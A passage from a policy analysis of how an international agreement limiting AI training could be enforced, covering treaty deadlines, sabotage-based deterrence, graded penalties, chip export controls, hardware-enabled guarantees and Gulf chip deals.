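| 100,000 | Easy | 7 hours | 6 days |

A secret violation would be fairly slow, because a cluster small enough to hide takes a long time to do much training. An open violation could be very fast. The largest data centres are easy to see, but their owners could finish a forbidden training run before other governments agreed on a response.

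Suppose a country expels the inspectors from a data centre with 10,000 H100s and immediately starts a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. A rival complains at once. The run is just over half finished at the 36-hour deadline for acknowledging the complaint. It ends before the third day is over, two days before the country's explanation is due. If the rival requested a challenge inspection when the explanation was due and the Council agreed immediately, the country would have another 24 hours to admit the inspectors. That deadline would fall at the end of the sixth day, about three days after the run ended. On the faster assumptions of Scher and colleagues, the run would take only 28 hours and finish before the acknowledgement was due.

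The rival could skip the complaint and ask for an inspection. Inspectors could then arrive after 24 hours, when the run would be about a third complete. But a country that has just expelled one group of inspectors is unlikely to admit another. If that country were the United States or China, it could also stop the Council from ordering the inspection.

The comparison is a little unfair to the draft, because Scher and colleagues designed the complaints procedure for ambiguous cases. They hope it is fast enough that parties will wait for a ruling before attacking. Expelling inspectors leaves little ambiguity, and Article XII allows immediate action in an emergency.

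Crossing the limit would not create a superintelligence either. Companies have trained many models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so other countries would probably have longer than three days before they were in serious danger, though nobody knows how much longer. But a defector could save time by training its best existing model further, and 10,000 chips could do the forbidden 10²³ FLOP of extra training in about seven hours.

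The 12-month notice period has the same weakness. In a year, 10,000 unmonitored H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 100 times the limit for a single run. The notice period gives other states time to respond only if inspectors can still monitor the chips during it.

### Who would act against the United States or China

The United States and China could probably stop a small country that defected if they acted together. If one of them defected, only the other would have much chance of stopping it by force, and doing so would mean attacking a nuclear power.

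In the earlier inequality, C would then include the risk of nuclear war, so V, the value of stopping the violation, would have to be enormous. It might be if a government believed that a rival's superintelligence would destroy or dominate it. But the draft sets its limits well below the level that Scher and colleagues consider dangerous, to leave a margin for error. The first forbidden run could therefore be smaller than the one that produced GPT-4, which did no obvious harm. Few governments would risk a nuclear war over such a run. The margin gives them more time to respond but also a reason to delay, and the defector could continue in steps that each seemed too small to fight over.

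Scher and colleagues reply that leaders who understood the danger would probably be willing to act, if necessary with limited military force. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) develops the argument by comparing the agreement to a wartime alliance, in which rivals can cooperate at great cost because they fear something else more than each other. Churchill, a lifelong opponent of communism, supported the Soviet Union as soon as Hitler invaded it. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. US spending on the Second World War peaked at more than 40 per cent of the country's annual output.

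The comparison explains why the United States and China might sign. It explains less about what would happen if one of them defected, because in most of these cases the enemy was outside the alliance. MIRI concedes that the threat from AI is not external in the same way. In the scenario it considers plausible, one superpower is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has only enough doubt to hesitate. The less worried country would be more likely to defect, perhaps after a change of leader, and the more worried one would have to decide whether to attack it.

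### Whether the target would accept a strike

Article XII of the draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not one. States have long disagreed about how far the right covers attacks that have not yet happened. By signing, the parties would accept a very broad reading of the right among themselves.

Even so, the ban on reprisals protects only an attack that meets the article's conditions. A government whose data centre had been destroyed could say that the evidence was weak or the attack disproportionate. If it were right, the ban would not apply, and a deadlocked Council could not settle the argument. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in 2025 as precedents, but neither country accepted the attacks as legitimate, and both left inspectors without access.

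The ban could still give a government that wanted to avoid a war an excuse not to retaliate, and it could make other countries less willing to side with the target. Neither effect seems strong enough for an attacker to depend on.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such agreements usually leave the threat of force unstated. They made it explicit because they think deterrence is central to the agreement and works better when everyone understands the consequences. Doing so also let them include safeguards against misuse. Britain's vagueness in July 1914 about whether it would go to war supports their case to some extent.

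An explicit threat makes the agreement harder to ratify, because legislators would have to approve a text that allows a rival to bomb their own country's data centres. Complying would also make a country easier to attack, because each party has to gather its chips in declared facilities and provide a register of where they are. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that such chips are easier to disable. Iran's enemies have attacked nuclear sites whose locations they knew. The added danger is smaller for the largest data centres, whose locations are already public or known to intelligence agencies.

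Scher and colleagues admit that no agreement could prevent a country from doing what it thinks necessary to protect itself. The United States and China could attack each other's data centres with or without Article XII. So if the parties trusted the article's limits on such attacks, those limits may be more valuable than its permission to attack.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists doubt that a treaty is needed for this kind of deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a country that tried to dominate the world with AI should already expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

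A rival would start with spying. It could then secretly corrupt a model's training data or make its chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also think putting a large project underground to protect it would be impractical, because construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

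Threats of sabotage avoid one weakness of security guarantees, because the country making the threat would be protecting itself rather than an ally. V is therefore large, and the threat hardly depends on the country's reputation. Covert sabotage also has a low C, since it is unlikely to start a war. But secrecy makes it a poor warning, because training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, and engineers who blame a software fault will start again.

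Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument into three claims, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. The first is that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. The second is that China would attack and delay American development by at least six months. The third is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney puts the probability of the first claim at about 70 per cent, and of each later one at about 60 per cent if the earlier ones hold. The probability that all three hold is therefore about 25 per cent.

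There are reasons to doubt each claim. Many influential people in China seem sceptical that current methods will lead to superintelligence. Even if they changed their minds, China might fear American retaliation, or expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models. AI also improves gradually, so there may be no moment when an attack is clearly justified. And American officials have seen China issue "final warnings" before without acting on them.

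Delaney also answers these objections, arguing that a threat can deter without a precise red line. Russia does not know exactly what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot one down, but it is probably more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. China could also make its intentions clear by starting with small attacks and escalating.

These are one researcher's rough estimates, but they show how much would have to go right. One of them is a 60 per cent chance that China would attack if it expected to lose its power. In the earlier example, a challenger with 400 to gain and 40 to lose held back only if it put the chance of punishment at 91 per cent or more. At 60 per cent, it would gain 136 on average, so it would take the risk.

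MIRI has a different objection. Some governments and companies may be so confident of winning the race, and so unconcerned about losing control, that no threat will stop them. MIRI concludes that other countries would have to make it impossible to build superintelligence by unsafe methods.

The plan proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues overlaps with the MIRI draft. Hendrycks and colleagues think a treaty would be "toothless" without verification and that states will break treaties if nobody threatens force. They want countries to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, and they suggest formal understandings not to fortify data centres. The MIRI draft includes both inspections and the threat of force. It also sets a red line by making any run above 10²⁴ FLOP a violation, whether or not anyone can prove that the run is dangerous.

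The MIRI draft would stop AI from advancing, perhaps for decades, whereas deterrence by sabotage would let both countries keep improving their systems as long as neither frightened the other too much. Delaney notes that supporters of such deterrence may want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing and disrupt it without missiles. Weaker security could also make it easier for criminals to steal a dangerous model.

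### Middle powers and graded penalties

Under another plan, a coalition of middle powers would act without waiting for the United States and China. Its members would jointly threaten to penalise any country that tried to build superintelligence, even a superpower. Some of these countries have leverage. The Netherlands could withhold ASML's chip-making machines, and two or three companies, mostly South Korean, dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need.

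Withholding these goods would work slowly. Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip stays useful for a few years, so a superpower that lost its suppliers could keep training with the chips it had. If the United States defected, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would also have to punish the country they rely on for defence, and Washington could threaten to withdraw its troops. The coalition looks more useful for making it more expensive for a superpower to race, and perhaps for persuading it to negotiate, than for stopping a breakout.

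The book's version of the MIRI draft would also give middle powers more influence. Eight members of the Executive Council could find the United States or China in violation, which would at least give other countries a common basis for sanctions.

The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage favours graded penalties with clear triggers. Articles XI and XII of the MIRI draft list penalties of increasing severity, from extra monitoring to military strikes, but do not specify which violation leads to which penalty. Under a scheme that did, for example, a country that submitted its chip register late might face extra inspections, while one that hid a cluster would have to give it up. The reported plan for a ceasefire in Ukraine uses the same idea.

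Graded penalties are more credible because a mild response demands little of the enforcers. Governments that would never bomb a data centre over missing paperwork might well send more inspectors. Responding to small violations also lets governments practise reaching agreement before a serious one occurs.

A patient violator could accept the lower penalties and keep each step just below the next trigger. A gradual response would also be too slow against a run that takes 2.9 days. It would help to attach the heavy penalties to steps a country must take before the run, such as expelling inspectors or disconnecting cameras. Other governments could see these steps within hours, and they would not have to prove what the chips were computing.

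### Whether anyone could verify compliance

A common objection to all these agreements is that nobody could check whether countries were complying, since forbidden training can run on the same chips as permitted work.

Scher and colleagues agree that current chips cannot be trusted to report on themselves. They expect secure built-in monitoring to take another two to five years to develop, so their draft relies on inspectors with physical access. If inspectors still could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off. To find hidden clusters, governments would combine sales records, power use, satellite images and spying. The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

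This answer is fairly convincing for large training runs but weaker for research, which the draft also restricts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential, so intelligence agencies might be able to track them. But Scher and colleagues concede that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about seven. Another discovery like it could make a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips as useful as one of 7,000.

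### Whether China would bargain in good faith

Some critics object that China would sign an agreement and then cheat. Violations could also occur even if Beijing intended to comply. In the 2010s, local officials in some Chinese provinces under-reported pollution and disabled air-quality monitors to protect their industries, until the central government sent its own inspectors. Local officials might similarly protect an AI company they saw as a source of growth.

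In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to suspect each other of hiding chips, so each country would run its own checks, with its own inspectors at the other's data centres. Delaney adds that if China feared superintelligence enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own projects. China already accepts international inspectors at some of its civil nuclear plants, which is mildly encouraging.

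American good faith is also in doubt. The United States left the Iran deal while Iran was complying, and Trump has said openly that a country in the lead does not want to share. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September 2026 summit may be close to the most the relationship can support, according to VOA.

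Either country's reasons for complying could also change after it signs. In November 2026 Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they were allowed to buy, because China was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. If it catches up, it will have less to lose from being cut off from foreign chips, and the other parties will need another penalty that China takes seriously.

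## Chip access as reward, penalty and source of dependence

Countries that make advanced chips can reward other countries for joining an agreement by selling them chips, and punish cheating by cutting off the supply. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement relies on both.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield models a proposal for AI chip exports on Article III of the NPT, which lets members export nuclear material and processing equipment to non-nuclear states only under IAEA safeguards. An International AI Agency would set standards for regulating the largest training runs, such as risk assessments beforehand and independent safety tests. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the standards. A country that failed could regain access by complying.

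The agreement would not affect ordinary electronics. Belfield and his colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips are relevant. The agreement would need few participants, because the key suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Their proposal starts with a registry of chips, which six large companies could largely fill in. Auditors would then trace missing chips to the last recorded owner. Later chips would have built-in security features, and members would refuse to supply countries outside the scheme only in the final phase.

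Belfield expects supplier governments to join because they would not want a "compute haven" with lax rules to undercut their own regulation. He acknowledges that other countries may resent the agreement, as many resent the NPT's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. China might see the agreement as hostile, but Belfield argues that American export controls already shut China out and that joining would at least offer a way back in. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because China can buy H200 chips under licence without joining.

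### Why a buyer may doubt the offer

A buyer has to believe that it will keep its access if it complies and lose it if it cheats. Let A be the value of access, a the chance that a complying country keeps it, and b the chance that a cheating country keeps it. The incentive to comply is then

(a − b)A.

Suppose access is worth 100 to a customer (A), who has a 0.9 chance of keeping it by complying (a) and a 0.2 chance of keeping it while cheating (b). The incentive to comply is 100 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 70, which outweighs a gain of 50 from cheating. If the supplier then cuts off some complying customers for unrelated reasons and a falls to 0.6, the incentive drops to 40 and no longer outweighs the gain, even though the supplier punishes cheats as reliably as before.

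American policy has given buyers reasons to lower their estimate of *a*. Besides the reversals over NVIDIA's H20, the Trump administration rescinded the AI Diffusion Framework about four months after it was announced in January 2025. According to *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025), the framework would have let a foreign company with strong security buy the equivalent of 320,000 H100s by 2027.

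There are also reasons to think b is above zero. A supplier loses revenue when it punishes a customer, and its chipmakers will lobby against the punishment. Smugglers can also replace some of the chips it withholds.

### Three ways to take computing power away

A supplier could stop selling a country new chips, cut off its access to chips it rents through the cloud, or disable chips already installed there. These penalties differ greatly in how quickly they take effect and how easily the supplier can reverse them.

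| Penalty | How soon it hurts | Can the supplier reverse it? | What the target keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop new sales | Months to years | Yes, though the buyer may have found another supplier | All its installed chips |
| Cut off cloud access | Minutes to hours | Yes, by restoring the accounts | Any chips it owns |
| Disable installed chips | From immediately to several months, depending on the design | Yes if software locks the chip, no if the chip destroys itself | Older or foreign chips without the locking device |

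Stopping chip sales to a country works poorly unless cloud companies also deny it access, because a country that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them abroad. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think it is impractical to deny a country the computing power of tens of thousands of chips, since so many customers can already use large clusters remotely.

Cutting off cloud access is fast enough to interrupt a training run, but only if the violator rents its chips. A government planning to break an agreement would have good reason to own them. Banks and hospitals that rent from the same provider could also lose services they depend on, so the supplier might hesitate to cut off access.

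### How long installed chips keep their value

Belfield argues that countries cannot usefully stockpile advanced chips, because each generation goes out of date within years or even months. But large cloud companies have typically depreciated their servers over five or six years, which suggests that chips stay useful for some time after they stop being the best.

Belfield thought the largest training run could grow from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 to 2 × 10²⁹ by 2030, or about 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, a country that matched the leader when chip sales stopped, and added no chips afterwards, would by a rough calculation have about 27 per cent of the leader's computing power after one year, 7 per cent after two and 2 per cent after three.

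But better algorithms would make the same chips more useful. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, three-year-old chips can do what would have taken 27 times as many when they were new. Stopping sales therefore hurts a country that wants to stay level with its rivals much more than one that wants to build a particular forbidden system.

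The penalty would also weaken under a strict agreement. If everyone stopped training larger models, the leader would no longer pull ahead, and a country cut off from new chips would lose less by relying on its old ones. Belfield's plan avoids this problem because it would let the largest training runs keep growing under safeguards.

### Chips that enforce the rules themselves

Disabling installed chips would require new hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* sets out a design that works as follows:

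1. A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second processor, the "guarantee processor". All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor.
2. The guarantee processor records what the chip does, such as how many operations it spends on a training run. Processors in different enclosures exchange authenticated messages, so they can add up a run that uses thousands of chips.
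3. The owner can use these records to prove a narrow claim, for example that a model took less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure or the model.
4. If the chip also enforces rules, the guarantee processor blocks forbidden work. It might stop a run at a FLOP limit, or refuse to continue until the model passes a safety test.
5. The software expires after a set time, such as three months. The chip then stops working unless the owner installs an update that carries the right digital signatures.
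6. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can no longer sign valid claims. It could also blow microscopic fuses that ruin the AI chip permanently.

The parties have to decide who can change the rules. The owner alone could hold that power, or a group of governments could share it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a simple international version in which a few major states act as "approvers" and chips accept new rules only if all of them sign. The states could instead vote. If changes needed 10 of 15 votes, a country would need six votes of its own to be sure of blocking them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that owners could deliver updates by any channel, so even chips kept off the internet could follow the rules.

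Automatic enforcement avoids the decision to act, which is where promises to punish usually fail. A chip that blocks a forbidden job prevents the violation, so no government has to decide whether responding is worthwhile. Governments decide when they agree on the rules, before they know who will want to break them. Expiring software also resembles the snapback procedure for Iran, in which sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them off.

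This advantage shrinks if governments use the chips as a discretionary penalty by refusing to renew a violator's operating licence. They would still have to decide to refuse, and the chips would work until the existing licence expired. In three months, 10,000 chips as fast as the H100 could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations at 40 per cent utilisation, more than training GPT-4 required. Licences would have to expire about every 2.9 days to keep the chips below 10²⁴ operations per licence.

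Some rules would be much harder to automate than a FLOP limit, because whether a computation is dangerous often depends on what someone does with the result, which the chip cannot detect. Nobody has yet produced devices of this kind that are secure enough for an agreement between great powers, and the designers expect early versions to compromise on both security and the complexity of the rules.

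### Off switches, secret keys and unrestricted chips

A country whose banks and armed forces depended on such chips would worry about who could turn them off. If every approver had to sign each renewal, any one of them could threaten to shut down the others' chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the existing rules when the approvers cannot agree on new ones. With only three approvers, though, two could still act together against the third. Chips could also fall back to a basic mode that always allowed small clusters and certain approved uses, but that would be hard to build into early versions.

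Making renewal too easy creates a different danger. If a single signature could extend the old rules, a government could publicly approve stricter ones and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

It would be worse if only one country tampered with its chips. Having secretly learned to unlock them, it could refuse to sign any change to the rules, leaving its rivals bound by limits it no longer followed. If renewal also required its signature, it could shut down its rivals' chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of such a disadvantage could make automatic enforcement unacceptable to major states.

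Aarne and Petrie therefore tend to favour chips that report what they have done but cannot block anything. If one country cheated, the other could abandon the limits at once, so the cheating country would gain only a small lead. Enforcement would again require a political decision, but an easier one than going to war, because a government that found its rival racing ahead would probably want to resume training anyway. Automatic enforcement would be better if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, which Aarne and Petrie do not find plausible at present.

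Resuming the race punishes the cheat only if the race itself is dangerous. Suppose a country values the present balance of power at 1, winning the race at 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe at 0. If cheating first gives it a 75 per cent chance of winning in the absence of a catastrophe, and c is the chance of a catastrophe, then cheating is worth

0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − c).

This is less than 1 when c is above about 11 per cent. Aarne and Petrie use a somewhat different calculation and get a threshold of about 10 per cent. But the result depends heavily on how much a government values winning. A government that valued winning at 3 would find cheating attractive until the risk of catastrophe reached 56 per cent, and one that dismissed the risk would not be deterred at all.

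A country with its own chip industry could also leave the agreement gradually by producing unrestricted chips, although building up a large stock would give others time to react. Aarne and Petrie suggest spreading chip production so that no country or bloc could make advanced chips alone, but China is working towards doing exactly that. Chips sold before the new devices existed would also remain unrestricted.

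### What the Gulf chip deals promised

Governments already trade chips for cooperation, especially in the Persian Gulf. In May 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, buy 18,000 of NVIDIA's latest chips as a first step. The administration was also reportedly considering letting G42, the main AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), buy the equivalent of more than a million H100s by 2027. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought that many chips could be enough for the world's largest training cluster. They wanted buyers to cut their ties to Chinese investors and suppliers, and to stop Chinese customers from training advanced models on the chips remotely.

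The UAE committed to matching its American-supplied computing with investment in AI infrastructure in the United States, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026). The first advanced chips under the partnership arrived in May 2026, a year after the agreement (Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026)).

By then the UAE was fighting alongside the United States. It carried out dozens of air strikes on Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. On 10 July the US Commerce Department loosened its export rules for the UAE, citing the country's "key role" in the war (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*).

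The new rule lets UAE government agencies and eight American technology companies bring advanced chips into the country without a licence. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can do so for only 270 days, after which they must become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list (Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026)). Their permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless the US government acts (Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026)).

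This is a weak promise. The Commerce Department can amend its own rule, and the Emirati companies have the least secure place in it. A later administration might also be less generous. In January 2025 a group including Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who is the UAE's national security adviser and controls G42, agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of a Trump family cryptocurrency company. Democrats call this a major conflict of interest, which the White House denies.

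The reward also sets an awkward precedent for an AI compute agreement. The UAE had promised to prevent chip diversion, but it gained wider access partly by joining a war. Other buyers could reasonably conclude that good safeguards alone will not secure their supply.

### Whether anyone promised to defend the data centres

Gulf governments hoped that hosting American AI would give Washington a reason to protect them. Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing* quotes the analyst Steven Cook calling AI "the mother of all insurance policies", but describes the idea as untested.

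On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that Amazon had designed its UAE network to survive the loss of one of its three zones, but the strikes disabled two. Several large banks reported disruptions. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work. Amazon declined to comment on that claim.

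Iran later expanded its target list to 29 technology facilities in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The journal also quotes a researcher who warned that commercial data centres "lack dedicated air defenses". In May, *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argued that the attacks had not ended the region's AI ambitions. The chip deliveries and the July rule support this view, but the damaged Amazon sites were still offline in September (Hindustan Times, *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, 2026).

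The data centres did not deter Iran, and their American connections may have made them more attractive targets. As with the attacks on Qatar, the case provides little evidence of whether Washington would enter a war to protect them, because the United States was already at war.

The UAE had also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, less than seven weeks before the strikes. According to VOA, the State Department said at the group's launch that it aimed to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure others. An Emirati minister said membership would bring technology, joint investments and "seats on the table" (The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026)), but he did not mention military protection.

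The San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine other Pax Silica members signed on 15 November 2026, goes a little further. The text, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls the safeguarding of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure "a shared endeavor". It lists ports, communications, energy systems and digital platforms but does not name data centres, though its reference to physical and digital systems behind AI supply chains is broad enough to include them.

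But the declaration does not promise to defend anything or create a duty to respond to an armed attack. It also sets no deadline and names nobody to decide. Its main practical step is to set up working groups, one of which will cover security and resilience. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that an Emirati official met The Boring Company, which digs tunnels, at the meeting where countries signed the declaration, and discussed protecting infrastructure from "asymmetric threats".

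No published Gulf chip deal or Pax Silica text is known to promise military defence of a data centre. The nearest American commitment is Trump's 2025 order on Qatar, which covers attacks on "critical infrastructure" and so could cover attacks on a data centre. That order is a security promise separate from the chip deals, and the UAE has no known equivalent.

### Lessons from nuclear fuel

The UAE has accepted similar dependence before. In a 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, it gave up uranium enrichment and reprocessing and relied on foreign suppliers for reactor fuel. Many countries buy fuel abroad, and suppliers have long tried to persuade them that they do not need their own enrichment plants.

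India's experience shows how such a promise can fail. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched fuel for India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress passed a law requiring customers to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites. India refused, and American deliveries soon ended. In India's view, the United States had changed the terms of a contract, though Washington considered the change a reasonable response to proliferation. France agreed to take over the supply in 1982.

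In the 1970s, Iran lent $1 billion towards Eurodif, a French-led uranium enrichment company, and held an indirect stake in it. After the 1979 revolution, the two sides quarrelled over payments and deliveries, and Iran never received the enriched uranium. Iranian officials have since cited this as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

The IAEA owns a fuel bank in Kazakhstan to make the supply of reactor fuel more reliable. It can hold 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run a large reactor for about three years. A country that meets its safeguards obligations can buy from the bank if exceptional circumstances interrupt its normal supply. Donors paid for the bank in advance, so a customer does not need the donors' legislatures to vote for help during a crisis.

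A bank of AI chips would be harder to maintain. Uranium fuel keeps its value in storage, but on the earlier growth figures, a chip reserve that matched the leader's computing power would provide only 7 per cent of the leader's computing power two years later, so the agency would have to keep replacing the chips. It could instead hold rights to a share of future production, but it would still need the manufacturer to make the chips and the manufacturer's government to allow their export. Tarapur also had another supplier to turn to, while buyers of the most advanced chips have very few.

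### Choices for states without frontier AI

A country that cannot build the most advanced AI could rely on one superpower, supporting its AI effort in the hope that it will win the race and then respect the country's independence. Some analysts call this the "Vassal's Wager." The UAE has come close to making this bet openly. "We are not hedging," its ambassador to Washington said in May 2026, according to Khaleej Times.

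The wager has the weakness Powell identified in bargains between rising and declining states. The patron needs its client most before it wins, and may have little reason to keep its promises afterwards. Even before the patron wins, alignment does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis, as Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) warns. When Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities, the first 12 partners given access were mostly American technology companies and banks. Britain's AI Security Institute also got access, but most governments did not. The article recommends that middle powers share information about threats and negotiate with AI companies as a group.

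Countries that supply the AI industry have more bargaining power. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that American allies demand the same access to advanced AI as American companies and armed forces. If Washington refused, they could threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that this is far outside current politics. Washington might also doubt such a threat from East Asian allies, because they depend on it for protection.

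A more realistic version is for a host government to offer AI companies land, power and secure data centres in exchange for guaranteed access. The host could seize the chips if a company broke its word, but it would lose most of this leverage if the chips needed a licence from Washington to keep working. Hosts therefore have reason to ask who can disable the chips before they agree to pay for the data centres.

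Forethought also worries that the United States might withdraw access once superintelligence had made it too powerful to need its allies. Forethought suggests that the allies obtain the means to destroy American data centres if this happened. The threat would be very hard to believe, since carrying it out would mean attacking a nuclear-armed protector that had just become stronger.

Building an independent frontier system would avoid some of this dependence, but Belfield estimates that a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP would need tens of millions of H100-class chips, about five gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars. Forethought advises middle powers against trying to catch up on their own, but Belfield thinks a joint project might be competitive if it combined Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and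 Scandinavia. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, which could have provided initial funding.

Belfield regards this as a distant second best to a US-led project. The East Asian members would still need American protection, and he doubts that they could defend themselves, or that Britain and France could protect them, if the United States threatened to withdraw.
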